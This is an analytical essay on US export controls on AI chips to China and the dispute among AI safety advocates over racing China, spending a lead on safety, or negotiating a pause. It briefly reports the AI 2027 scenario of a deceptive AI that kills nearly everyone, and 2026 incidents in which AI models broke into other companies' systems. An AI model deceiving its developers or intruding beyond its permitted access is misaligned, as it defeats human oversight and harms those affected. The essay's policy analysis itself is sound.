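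The official justification for the rules is only weak evidence of what officials privately thought. The law lets them restrict exports for national security or foreign policy reasons, so an official who feared superintelligence would have had to justify the rules in much the same words. The timing is more informative, because the rules came out seven weeks before ChatGPT. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT's release, key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI, and ideas such as a "decisive strategic advantage" for whoever built it first spread through Washington. Fear of AGI may have motivated some of the drafters, but it probably wasn't what persuaded Biden.

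### How much influence did they have?

The case for great influence starts with the people who worked on the controls. Transformer, which is mainly funded by Open Philanthropy, cites a WIRED report that traced the key work to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, among them Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan. Gregory Allen of CSIS, another Washington think tank, told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government in thinking through the policy. A former Commerce official said that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in", and that he and his colleagues stretched the existing law as far as it could go.

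Davis's 2023 claim in Jacobin that longtermists were "key players" therefore holds up well if people from CSET count as longtermists. His later Jacobin claim, that CSET seemed to have carefully directed the controls, is too strong. The former CSET staff acted as officials with the backing of the president's closest foreign-policy adviser, and Commerce, Defense, Energy and State all took part. Triolo says that CSET's alumni heavily influenced Sullivan's thinking, which is plausible, but Sullivan also influenced which views he heard by hiring people whose published views he could read in advance.

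The drafters consulted officials from all these departments, which also weakens one of Triolo's criticisms, that nobody brought together a broader group of people who understood China, supply chains and the chip industry. His criticism is stronger if he means independent experts and companies, because the rules surprised Nvidia and the bureau wrote them without first asking for public comments.

Other people had already laid the groundwork for controls. Trump's first administration restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, but suppliers could avoid the restrictions by shipping from outside the United States. In 2020 it responded by applying the foreign direct product rule to Huawei. It also restricted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its best machines to China. McGuire says that his colleagues saw a chokepoint in the supply chain, and that the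 Trump administration "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off". Biden told his staff to keep the controls narrow but, on competition with China in general, to "go for the jugular". Both parties in Congress welcomed the controls, and many Republicans wanted them to go further.

Without the CSET group, Washington would very probably still have tightened its controls on Chinese chipmaking within a year or two. A ban on selling AI chips to a whole country is the part least likely to have happened without them, at least so early, because earlier controls had mostly targeted specific companies. When Trump returned to office with few specialists around him, he was willing to sell China AI chips that Biden's rules would have blocked, which suggests that hostility to China isn't enough to produce a chip ban and that it also matters which officials are involved. This judgement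 depends on the accounts of former officials, many of them anonymous, who have some reason to exaggerate their own influence.

#### Was it fear of AI?

Davis also claims that the drafters wanted the controls because they feared advanced AI in authoritarian hands. This fits Matheny best and Buchanan less well. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner, for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), that his whole career had been about keeping America ahead of China in AI and making AI safe. Judged by ties, someone who worked at an institute funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy belongs to the AI risk community. But an official who got his job through the community can still support a policy for reasons that most of Washington shared.

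People who remember CSET's early years defend it differently, saying it was known for playing down Chinese progress in AI because its staff thought exaggerated fears would feed an arms race. Helen Toner, one of its founding team, often wrote against hawkish views of China. This is a good answer to the charge that CSET spread alarm but a poor one to the charge that it promoted the controls, because cutting off foreign machines works better if China is behind and depends on them. One defender in the community argued that some supporters liked the controls because they set China back without directly speeding up American AI. That position is coherent for someone who fears a race, as long as China doesn't respond by racing harder.

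Critics also complain about conflicts of interest. The Washington Examiner obtained documents showing that Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House under a law that lets universities lend staff to the government. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and Moskovitz, whose money funded CSET, had also invested in Anthropic, which later lobbied to keep the controls. But the government repaid Georgetown each month, so Open Philanthropy did not pay Buchanan's salary while he wrote policy. Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and his senior staff. Anthropic is also an unlikely reason for a chip ban, because in 2021 it was a small research company with nothing to sell.

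Donors had a less direct and probably larger effect by deciding which experts would have salaries, colleagues and publications when a new administration went looking for staff. The Washington Examiner makes a similar point, noting that donors often support people who already agree with them. Open Philanthropy used the same method again with the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that such fellows might serve their funders instead of the public.

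### Lobbying to keep the controls

Nvidia responded to the rules by designing the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips to stay under the limit. Officials argued for months over where to set a new limit, and in October 2023 the government banned both chips. It extended the controls to memory chips and more equipment in December 2024. In January 2025, in Biden's last days in office, it issued the AI diffusion rule, a licensing system for AI chips across most of the world. Trump withdrew that rule in May.

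By then Anthropic had become one of the controls' most prominent defenders. According to Triolo, Dario Amodei had warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies build AI quickly while restricting its rivals' access to chips, then offer other countries a share of the benefits. He called this an entente strategy and, according to Transformer, credited it to a RAND draft. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House to maintain strict controls. Two months later Clark said people had made too much of DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap and capable model had startled investors that January. But he said it "might become a closer competitor" if it had arbitrarily large amounts of compute.

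Anthropic gains from such a policy, since it sells models that compete with DeepSeek's and doesn't sell chips. Nvidia has the opposite interest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" to China, despite growing evidence of smuggling. Several people told The Wire China that Nvidia's representatives privately dismissed supporters of the controls as dumb or uninformed. Neither company is neutral, though that doesn't make its arguments wrong.

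The dispute then turned to the H20, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2023 limits. It was weak for training but useful for running already-trained models. Trump's government banned its sale to China in April 2025, then agreed in August to allow it in return for 15% of the revenue, after Huang had lobbied the president in person. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, security experts and officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep" (Phenomenal World, 2025). In December Trump agreed to license the much more powerful H200. In January 2026 Amodei said in Davos that this was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

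Davis had argued that CSET's network was still powerful in Washington and "gives no appearance" of having suffered under Trump. The two reversals make this hard to believe. Officials told The Wire China that the new administration had gutted the National Security Council, where much of the network had worked, and that export controls now came second to trade talks. The controls have lasted partly because people outside the network also want them. Liza Tobin, who worked on China for both Trump and Biden, objected to the H20 deal because it gave Beijing time to become self-sufficient in chips, an argument that a China hawk with no interest in AGI could make.

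Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) claims that the critics' concerns depend on superintelligence being close, which is true of only some of them. Amodei's comparison with nuclear weapons makes little sense if AI is an ordinary product, but the objections in the letter were about America's military and economic edge and would have been raised in any case. Brookings also judged in February 2026 that AI progress had levelled off, which the rest of that year did not bear out. But it was right that someone who expects superintelligence soon has a much stronger reason to keep the chips at home, because on that view a lead of even a few months could decide who controls it.

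## Why do some people who fear AI want America to stay ahead?

The usual reason is that a lead gives a developer time. A developer two years ahead of its nearest rival can stop for a few months to check that its AI is safe, while one two weeks ahead would lose its lead by doing the same. People who fear AI also give other, independent reasons. They think AI would be easier to manage with fewer companies at the frontier, they fear what a dictatorship would do with superintelligence, and some believe Beijing will accept limits only once it is clearly behind.

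Some of the people who give these reasons for keeping America ahead want American companies to go faster. Others want the companies to slow down, and think chip controls would make slowing down less risky.

### A lead as time to spend

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead would give America more time for safety work. He expects AI to take over AI research and improve itself very quickly. During this period, he thinks, its makers may need to delay for six months or give much of their computing power to safety research. He argues that if America led China by only two months, it would have "no margin at all for safety" and would keep racing, whereas a two-year lead would let it use some of that time to make AI safer.

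In February 2025, Dario Amodei told Schneider (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, that a country two years ahead might spend six months making its AI safe and still be in front. If America and China were level, he said, America would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate everyone else. He admitted that the plan to use a lead this way might not work.

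The argument amounts to a sum. Suppose, purely for illustration, that America is six months ahead. Chip controls add three months, because Chinese developers have to wait longer for computing power. Theft and copying take away two. That leaves

6 + 3 − 2 = 7 months

that Americans could spend on safety before China drew level. Without the controls they would have four. The sum makes several assumptions:

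1. America really is six months ahead. Estimates vary a lot. In January 2025 Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, judged that the Chinese lab's V3 model came close to American models seven to ten months older. Later that year Scott Alexander put America's advantage in computing power at one to two years.
2. Controls add three months, and China does not win them back by smuggling chips or trying harder.
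3. Thieves and imitators gain only two months. Aschenbrenner thought that, with the labs' security as it was in 2024, China could steal the key methods or even a finished model, which would wipe out the lead.
4. The other American companies wait too.
5. The leader spends the lead on safety, not on more products or a bigger lead.
6. A few extra months of work would make the AI noticeably safer.

Even if all of these hold, nobody would want to spend the full seven months, because China would have caught up by the time the Americans resumed. In Amodei's example the Americans spend a quarter of their lead, which here would be about seven and a half weeks. The controls account for a little over three of those weeks.

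The assumption about other American companies is probably the hardest to satisfy. If the second-place lab is in San Francisco and one month behind, the leader can slow down for only a month before losing its lead, however far back China is. Amodei responds that Congress can bind every American lab with one law, while nobody can do the same for the United States and China. But in June 2026 he was still asking for such a law. Until one passes, no single company can safely use most of the lead over China.

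### Slowing the rival

Amodei told Schneider that a country can stay ahead by going faster or by holding the other side back. Going faster leaves less time to be careful. He thought America would need to go somewhat faster anyway, but that controls could widen the gap without reducing that time.

In his essay on DeepSeek, he explained why he expected export controls to work. He thought an AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would need millions of chips. Smugglers could supply tens of thousands, and DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of various kinds, some bought legally. But a million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, and trade on that scale is hard to hide. He thought that if China could get millions of chips, the world would have two AI powers, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry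 into military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a while, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to build better AI.

Amodei also conceded that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. He thought this hardly mattered, because the critical period would be over by 2030 at the latest. His case for controls therefore depends heavily on that forecast. If superintelligence takes until 2040, the lead gained from controls will have ended before it was needed.

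In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Alexander compared how much safety rules and chip sales to China would reduce America's lead. He estimated that America had about ten times as much computing power as China. The safety laws then under discussion mostly required the biggest companies to publish safety plans, test their models for catastrophic abilities and protect whistleblowers. He estimated that testing would cost perhaps $25 million for a model that cost $25–75 billion to train. People at the labs told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1% of training costs, and he allowed another 1% for the next round of rules. Together, these would reduce America's advantage from 10 times China's computing power to about 9.8 times.

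Selling China advanced chips would do far more damage. Alexander cited a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a sale then under discussion would cut America's advantage to about twofold. The institute also forecast that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate.

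Alexander reckons that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, the safety rules would shorten America's lead by three to six days by cutting the advantage from 10 to 9.8, while the chip sale would shorten it by 8 to 17 months by cutting the advantage from 10 to 2. These times are rough, but the sale would shorten the lead about eighty times as much as the rules whatever a tenfold advantage is worth. Even if the rules added 10% to training costs, as Alexander allows they might, the sale would shorten the lead about seventeen times as much. Someone who opposes safety rules because of China should therefore care much more about chip sales. Alexander noticed that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed the rules and also worked to loosen the chip export controls.

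These figures cover only rules on how companies train and test models. They don't cover a pause or the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner and Amodei have in mind, which would use up a real part of the lead.

Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar view of chip sales, although he thinks that if America wins by going as fast as it can, AIs will end up in charge, not Americans. He considers it absurd to protect America's lead in making chips by giving up its lead in having them. He argues that Nvidia can sell all the chips it makes to Western buyers, so a ban on sales to China costs it little. Alexander adds that every chip sold to China is one that America can't use.

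Their argument weakens Amodei's claim that controls hold China back without speeding America up. If Nvidia sells every chip it can make, a chip kept out of China goes to another buyer, quite possibly an American lab. So during a shortage, controls also give America more computing power. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants America to have a bigger lead, but it should matter a good deal to someone who supports controls because they think controls won't change when superintelligence arrives.

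### Who would have it

Another argument for export controls concerns the number of AI developers rather than the length of America's lead. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* replies to Zilan Qian, who argued that Americans should not describe controls as AI safety. It compares chips with nuclear technology and argues that the danger grows as more people hold powerful AI. By reducing that number, controls make everyone safer, it argues, including people who resent them.

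The 2013 race model gives this view some support. With the figures used earlier, removing one of five equal teams lowers the risk of disaster from 50% to about 38%. If the team removed is Chinese, the remaining four may also be subject to the same legislature. But the model doesn't account for where teams are based, so it supports removing an American lab just as well.

The reply to Qian acknowledges that researchers who agree that few people should hold powerful AI can't agree on who those people should be, and that Americans tend to assume it should be them. As a compromise, it suggests ending chip sales to China but letting Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, with checks for dangerous uses. Amodei told Schneider that a chip in China can train one model after another, while an American company can cut off a Chinese customer's rented computers at once. He still wanted renting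 stopped eventually, at least on a large scale.

Aschenbrenner thinks it matters a great deal which country has superintelligence. He compares a country that has it to the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and destroyed a large, dug-in army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. He thinks AI could do decades of weapons research in a few years, so a lead of one to three years would be as decisive, even against an enemy with nuclear weapons.

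He also thinks a dictatorship armed with superintelligence might never end. Past dictators needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse orders or join a revolt. A ruler with robot soldiers that always obey, and AI that watches every citizen for signs of dissent, would need none of them. Longtermists have a particular reason to worry, because a permanent tyranny would harm almost as many future people as extinction would.

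This fear applies to America as well as China. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warned that an automated army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and called for stronger legal limits on American governments too. The Decoder reported that in an earlier essay he had proposed using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", while worrying that too few people would control the technology. If only America had superintelligence, only one government could abuse it, but no rival could restrain that government.

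The strength of the argument depends on the chance that anybody can control a superintelligence. Suppose there is a 70% chance that its makers lose control, whichever country they work in. Their nationality then matters only in the other 30% of cases. Someone who puts that risk at 10% should care far more about who wins. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum debate, alesziegler, prefers the American political system to the Chinese one but opposes the controls because he expects any superintelligence built before 2050 to turn out badly, wherever it comes from.

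### Bargaining from strength

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for an early safety treaty "fanciful". If being months behind could mean being behind forever, each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to do the same. He would offer China a deal once America was clearly going to win. Beijing would accept American rules on dangerous AI in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs. He compares this to the offer of peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb.

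The difficulty with Aschenbrenner's deal is the period before America offers it. He expects the temptation to strike first to be "tremendous", because whoever is behind has only a short time to disable the leader's data centres. China would have to watch itself lose without attacking, and then trust a country that no longer needs its agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (who runs the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI), proposes that the great powers use this temptation to deter each other, since any state that rushes to build superintelligence can expect sabotage. It therefore opposes an American "Manhattan Project", though it still calls for Washington to track advanced chips and make more of them at home. Of the well-known arguments for American strength, this one depends least on America winning.

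Amodei is more doubtful than Aschenbrenner about any deal. He told Schneider that treaties might make things "10% safer" and that the two sides should take that 10%. He thought only convincing proof that AI endangered everyone would persuade rival superpowers to stop, and he advised people who wanted a pause to make finding it their first priority.

In the restraint game between Washington and Beijing, each government held back only if it was more than two-thirds sure that the other would. Suppose controls cut China's payoff from racing by one point, whether or not America races, and would be lifted if China agreed to hold back. Beijing would then need to be only one-third sure that Washington would hold back. But controls also strengthen America's position, which makes racing more attractive to it. If they add half a point to America's payoff from racing, Washington has to be about 83% sure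 of Beijing, up from 67%. So controls can make China readier to accept a deal but America less interested in offering one. People who support controls as a route to a treaty are relying on American leaders to want one even as America's lead gives them less reason to.

### Which futures do controls help in?

Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. He has sorted possible futures into four plans by how much people with power are willing to do for safety. In the forum debate, alesziegler and a supporter of controls used these plans to work out where they disagreed.

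| Plan | What safety depends on | Do controls help? |
|---|---|---|
| A | An international agreement | Disputed: they add leverage but may cost trust |
| B | A secure American lead that the government uses for safety | Both say yes |
| C | A leading company that spends its own lead | Disputed |
| D | Little more than the efforts of safety-minded staff | alesziegler says no |

The supporter thought controls were "great in Plan B/C worlds" and that these worlds were much more likely than Plan A. The supporter also doubted that lifting the controls would do much to improve the chances of an agreement. Alesziegler agreed about Plan B, but thought that in Plans C and D it made no difference whether the leading company was American or Chinese. He also thought Plan A was about as likely as the others. He would try for an agreement first and impose controls only if China refused, as governments impose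 sanctions for a stated offence.

The supporter seems right about Plan C when a careful American company's closest rival is Chinese, because controls then give the company more time. They give it almost no extra time when the closest rival is another American company, as has usually been the case in recent years. Alesziegler's claim that the leader's country doesn't matter holds only if Chinese and American companies are about equally likely to use a lead to work on safety. Neither he nor the supporter gave evidence on whether they are.

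So the case for controls is strongest in Plan B, which requires a government willing to restrict its own companies. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, while his administration was selling China better chips. On both counts, American policy was moving away from the futures in which controls help most.

### Racing, or holding back

The people who want America ahead fall into two groups, which disagree far more about what American companies should do than about China. Aschenbrenner belongs mainly to the first. He wants huge new data centres in the United States, much tighter security at the labs, and companies that work with the military and intelligence agencies. He would slow down only at the critical moment, and only if America were far enough ahead.

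*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and several others, including Alexander, shows what could go wrong with that plan. An American company discovers that its AI may be deceiving it while a Chinese rival is close behind. In one ending, the company keeps going for fear of losing, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the government gives the company the use of other American companies' computers, and the lead helps only because the people in charge decide to use part of it to build a safer system.

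By 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues were proposing a quite different programme, also called Plan A. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* names Greenblatt among the people behind it. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that it centres on a joint system of AI regulation with China. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues, because progress would be too fast for anyone to understand. His plan would buy time by prohibiting a rapid intelligence explosion.

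This plan depends on chips as much as the controls do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with their governments and accept inspections, and software on the chips would eventually let either Washington or Beijing halt a data centre's work. Alexander had already pointed out in 2025 that tags recording a chip's location would help to stop smuggling now and to verify a pause later. Someone can therefore support the system for enforcing chip controls as preparation for a treaty. But a treaty would also need China to accept that system, and the controls have never required its consent.

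Amodei has moved between the two groups. In early 2025 he accepted some acceleration and emphasised the need to beat China. In June 2026 he said that export controls and transparency laws, which he described as measures to "preserve optionality", had been all that seemed possible earlier but were no longer enough. He now wanted outside experts to test the most powerful models and the government to have the power to block their release. Three months later he argued in his essay on pacing that American companies should slow down together, by no more than their lead over China.

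Under that condition, a pause can last no longer than the lead. If the lead is seven months, as in the illustration, American companies could stop for at most seven months, or for two if they were more cautious. Such a pause may be enough for someone like Amodei, who thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger and can hope to widen the lead that far. It would be too short for someone who thinks making superintelligence safe will take a decade, because no plausible set of controls would put China ten years behind. That person needs an agreement with Beijing, and should judge each chip control mainly by whether it makes that agreement more likely.

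## Why do critics inside AI safety call the China-hawk turn a mistake?

Critics inside AI safety say the hawkish turn on China makes the race more dangerous and an agreement to stop it harder to reach. They fear superintelligence as much as the hawks do, and several want nobody to build it for many years. Some had disliked the chip controls from the start, but the argument became heated in November 2024, when a commission that advises Congress called for a government race to AGI.

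### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study relations between the two countries. The first recommendation in the commission's annual report, published on 19 November 2024, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which the commission defined as a system at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, a newsletter essay published that week, describes the commission as well respected in Washington. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI and that it was critical for the United States to get there first.

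The commission wanted government and companies to work together but gave no specific investment plan, according to a Reuters story shared on the Effective Altruism Forum (Larks, 2024, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article published the same day as the commission's report, called its evidence "threadbare".

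Many readers of the forum suspected that their own movement had inspired the proposal. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* had come out that June. Ben West, who had helped moderate the forum, wrote in *Ben_West's Quick takes* (2021), a thread of short posts he began in 2021, that he used to find it "a bit silly and self important" to avoid talking about AI's power for fear of an arms race. He had assumed that defence leaders would never listen, but now they were listening. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought it plausible that Aschenbrenner's essay had done enough harm to make the total effect of effective altruism negative. A participant called sapphire spent the day in tears and asked, "How could we have done something so terrible."

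There was little evidence that they had done it. David Mathers, another participant, searched the commission's report and found no mention of Aschenbrenner. Michael Dickens went through its list of witnesses and found only one organisation with ties to the movement, CSET, which supplied two testimonies. He skimmed both and found that their tone vaguely favoured a race, but neither clearly called for one. The commissioners could have absorbed Aschenbrenner's argument without citing it, since it had spread widely by then. Mathers thought Ivanka Trump sharing Aschenbrenner's essay online might matter more than the commission.

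The participants also disagreed about whether Aschenbrenner was one of them. He had worked for FTX's charitable fund and for an Oxford institute close to effective altruism, and Oliver Habryka said that Holden Karnofsky had mentored him. But he had not recently called himself an effective altruist, and many in the movement had criticised his essay. His ties place him in the AI risk community, so it is fair to ask the community about his essay. Nobody in the thread showed that the essay had led to the commission's recommendation.

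### Who had been hawkish?

Dickens thought the commission had either ignored effective altruists or heard only what suited it. He said the overwhelming majority of people working on AI safety thought that arms races were bad and that misalignment, an AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, was the greatest danger.

Habryka doubted that the people with influence agreed. He had heard that many of the policy specialists close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years, and that several key leaders "basically agreed with the China part of situational awareness". He acknowledged that this was hearsay, put the odds that it was true at about 50%, and asked Karnofsky, Jason Matheny and others to say where they stood. None of them joined the thread. He had also heard from many people, and was about 80% sure, that Dario Amodei had long been very hawkish and that the need to beat China was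 one of the main justifications for Anthropic's work on more capable models.

Amodei's published views changed. Paul Triolo recalls that in 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm" for safety catastrophes. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wanted a coalition of democracies to get ahead by building AI quickly and restricting its rivals' access to chips. Critics see him as recommending what he had warned against. He could consistently answer that a race is dangerous but that, once it has begun, losing it to a dictatorship would be worse. That answer assumes that China was already racing, and in 2024 there was little evidence that it was. His essays of autumn 2026 are closer to the 2017 warning, although he still wants America to slow down by no more than its lead.

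The participants had three explanations for the gap between ordinary members and influential ones. A participant who posts as AGB thought timing was partly responsible. AGB remembered "we need to beat China" as the mainstream opinion among effective altruists just before ChatGPT, and cited Scott Alexander's 2022 essay, which called China the biggest problem with regulating American labs. AGB thought a policy official who read it could well have reached the same position as the commission. Dickens pointed out that Alexander also conceded that a deal with China might be easier than making superintelligence safe. West remembered the period differently, but he spent more time with people who expected disaster and had taken up Eliezer Yudkowsky's line that monkeys shouldn't fight over who eats the poison banana first.

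If AGB is right, many in the community were hawkish early and changed their minds, while those who had already gone into government stayed hawkish. The papers Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan wrote at CSET in 2020 fit this account.

Habryka thought that spending time in Washington made people more hawkish, though he wasn't sure. In his view, being friendly to China was a serious handicap in policy work, and hardly anyone there could say both that AI would be immensely powerful and that there was no hurry to beat China to it. Nobody seems to have compared what people believed before and after they moved there. Hiring could produce the same pattern, because an administration that wants to be tough on China will choose specialists who already agree. Neither process explains Amodei, whose career was in Californian labs. For people like him, Dickens suggested either that anyone who starts an AGI company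 must already believe that building AGI is right, or that power corrupts.

A participant called Dicentra disagreed with this whole account, arguing, as noted above, that CSET under Matheny had tried to calm Washington's fears of Chinese AI. Habryka was grateful for Helen Toner's writing to that effect, but he considered the export controls a central example of hawkishness, because everything he had read in their favour was about beating China in AI. Dicentra accepted that the controls had a less calming effect, and said that some supporters had hoped to establish overwhelming dominance over China without speeding up American AI.

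The two descriptions of CSET are compatible, because its researchers could tell officials that China was behind and also advise them to keep it there. That assessment makes a race look less urgent, but the advice gives Beijing a reason to start one.

### Do controls spoil a later agreement?

Karthik Tadepalli called export controls "a declaration of hostility" in the thread under Larks's post. He argued that they push the two economies apart, which leaves each country with less to lose from an arms race and more to gain. He thought that anyone who wanted to prevent a race "couldn't pick a worse policy", and concluded that the AI specialists who supported controls must find a race acceptable. Habryka didn't go that far, but he had thought at the time that the controls would make a race worse. Seeing effective altruists celebrate them as a great success was one reason he came to expect that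 the movement's future work on AI policy would do more harm than good.

The most developed version of this criticism comes from alesziegler, who debated the sale of Nvidia chips to China on the forum in 2025 and 2026. He wants an international pause, and thinks hostile acts involving AI destroy the trust a pause would require. He also doubts that China would ever sign a deal that left it permanently behind. The preamble to its constitution and its official history are about recovering from a century in which stronger powers exploited China while it was technologically backward. A deal would therefore need to set the same limit for both countries, and America, which is ahead, would have to stop and let China catch up. The larger the American lead, the more Washington would be giving up. He suggests this may be why the superpowers limited their nuclear arsenals only after the Soviet Union had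 roughly caught up.

This fits the earlier example, in which controls made Beijing more willing to hold back but Washington less willing. It also shows a weakness in Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal once America has clearly won. The plan assumes that Beijing would accept an inferior position, which alesziegler thinks it would refuse.

The nuclear comparison can also support the other side. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, when America was far ahead, though the treaty restricted testing and not the number of weapons. In the 1970s they agreed to limit missiles while Western governments were still restricting sales of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc, so export controls don't rule out a treaty. However, the Soviet Union could build its own missiles, whereas an AI treaty would limit chips, which the export controls already restrict.

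Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong writer who generally welcomes American setbacks in AI, finds one argument for keeping chips in Western hands fairly solid. If Washington ever decides to ban AGI, controlling the supply chain would make it easier to enforce a ban or negotiate one with China. Whether chip controls help or hurt therefore depends on how Washington would use them, and so far it has not offered Beijing a deal that trades lifting them for a pause.

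Alesziegler has a second argument that doesn't depend on superintelligence. He says America normally reserves heavy trade restrictions for states it treats as outcasts, such as Russia, and that fear of the same treatment helps to deter countries from attacking their neighbours. In his view, restricting a basic component of consumer technology while otherwise not treating China as an outcast weakens that deterrent, because China already bears part of the punishment. He admits that the argument may be too abstract. He also understates the military importance of the restricted items. The 2022 rules covered the fastest AI chips and supercomputers, and the government justified the rules partly by citing nuclear weapons design. Russia suffered much broader sanctions after 2022, so China still has a great deal to lose by attacking Taiwan.

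### Is there anything to win?

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute denies that the race has a prize. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, replies to Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies, and especially to its call for "scaling quickly". Amodei hoped that the plan might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently on top. Tegmark's argument against it has three steps:

1. If the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety.
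2. Someone will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it.
3. An AGI that nobody controls takes power from the country that built it as well as from its rivals.

Tegmark calls the AI race a "suicide race" because both sides lose as soon as either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Tegmark noted that forecasts of AGI had moved much closer within a few years, while research on controlling it had gone more slowly than many expected. He said most alignment work teaches models not to say bad things rather than not to want bad things. He challenged companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI, and thought any company claiming to have a secret one was lying, because even a company that lost the race would be better off if the winner could control its AI, and so would have good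 reason to share its plan.

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Countries would set safety standards for it as they do for medicines and aircraft. A company would have to show, in numbers, that its system was safe, as the builder of a nuclear reactor must show that the risk of a meltdown is below 0.0001% a year. AGI would have to wait until someone could meet such a standard. Tegmark thinks each country would adopt these rules to protect itself, and that the United States and China could then press all other countries to follow.

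Gordon, a commenter, complained that people normally use "tool AI" for software that doesn't act on its own, whereas Tegmark's definition covers anything controllable. That makes the proposal little different from a call to build AI safely. Another commenter warned that a harmless assistant could still help someone write the code for a dangerous AI. Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would have to ban completely unrestricted assistants.

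The more important reply came from a commenter who guessed that Amodei put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5–25%, but the chance of permanent dictatorship, if nobody acted to prevent it, at 50–75%. The second range is the commenter's speculation, not Amodei's figure. Someone with those beliefs would see racing as a gamble they might win. A second reader added that a developer who expects to test AGI safely in a sealed laboratory has no reason to think the race is suicidal. Tegmark answered that even someone who feared dictatorship far more than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing way to control it. He said both countries could instead build powerful AI tools and keep deterring each other as they do now.

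His answer works if both countries would stop at AI tools and not build AGI. As evidence that they would, he said that China's leaders seemed more worried about extinction than Western ones, but his critic considered this weak. The incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems, strengthened his case on control and gave developers less reason to rely on sealed laboratories. But companies noticed and survived these failures, which fall well short of showing that AGI is impossible to control.

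In a LessWrong post, Tegmark later divided the field into camps, putting people who want to race to superintelligence "safely" in Camp A. A reader who reproduced the post in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* reluctantly concluded that most of effective altruism's money, power and influence was in that camp. The reader had largely stopped identifying with the movement. The division is a poor fit for people such as Alexander, who support chip controls partly to make a negotiated slowdown possible.

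### Who spends the lead, and on what?

Hawks want a lead because it would give the country that is ahead time to stop and check its AI. Critics expect the leader to use that time to get further ahead of China, which a lab can't do while it is paused. They can point to Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, where he hoped to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. A student of international relations, writing on the forum in early 2025, was struck by how casually he wrote this, since scholars have argued for decades about whether a single dominant power makes the world safer or provokes other countries to unite against it.

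Ruthenis rejects the argument that American companies should lead because they care more about safety or are easier to reform. He considers both claims long shots and would prefer a few extra years before AGI. OpenAI's decision to sell GPT-3, which Amodei had wanted to hold back, supports his doubts.

A leading company does sometimes delay out of caution. Anthropic gave up part of its lead by holding back Mythos in 2026, and it later postponed training its next model. But Anthropic's closest rival was OpenAI, so these decisions are weak evidence of how much of a national lead over China the American companies would together give up for caution.

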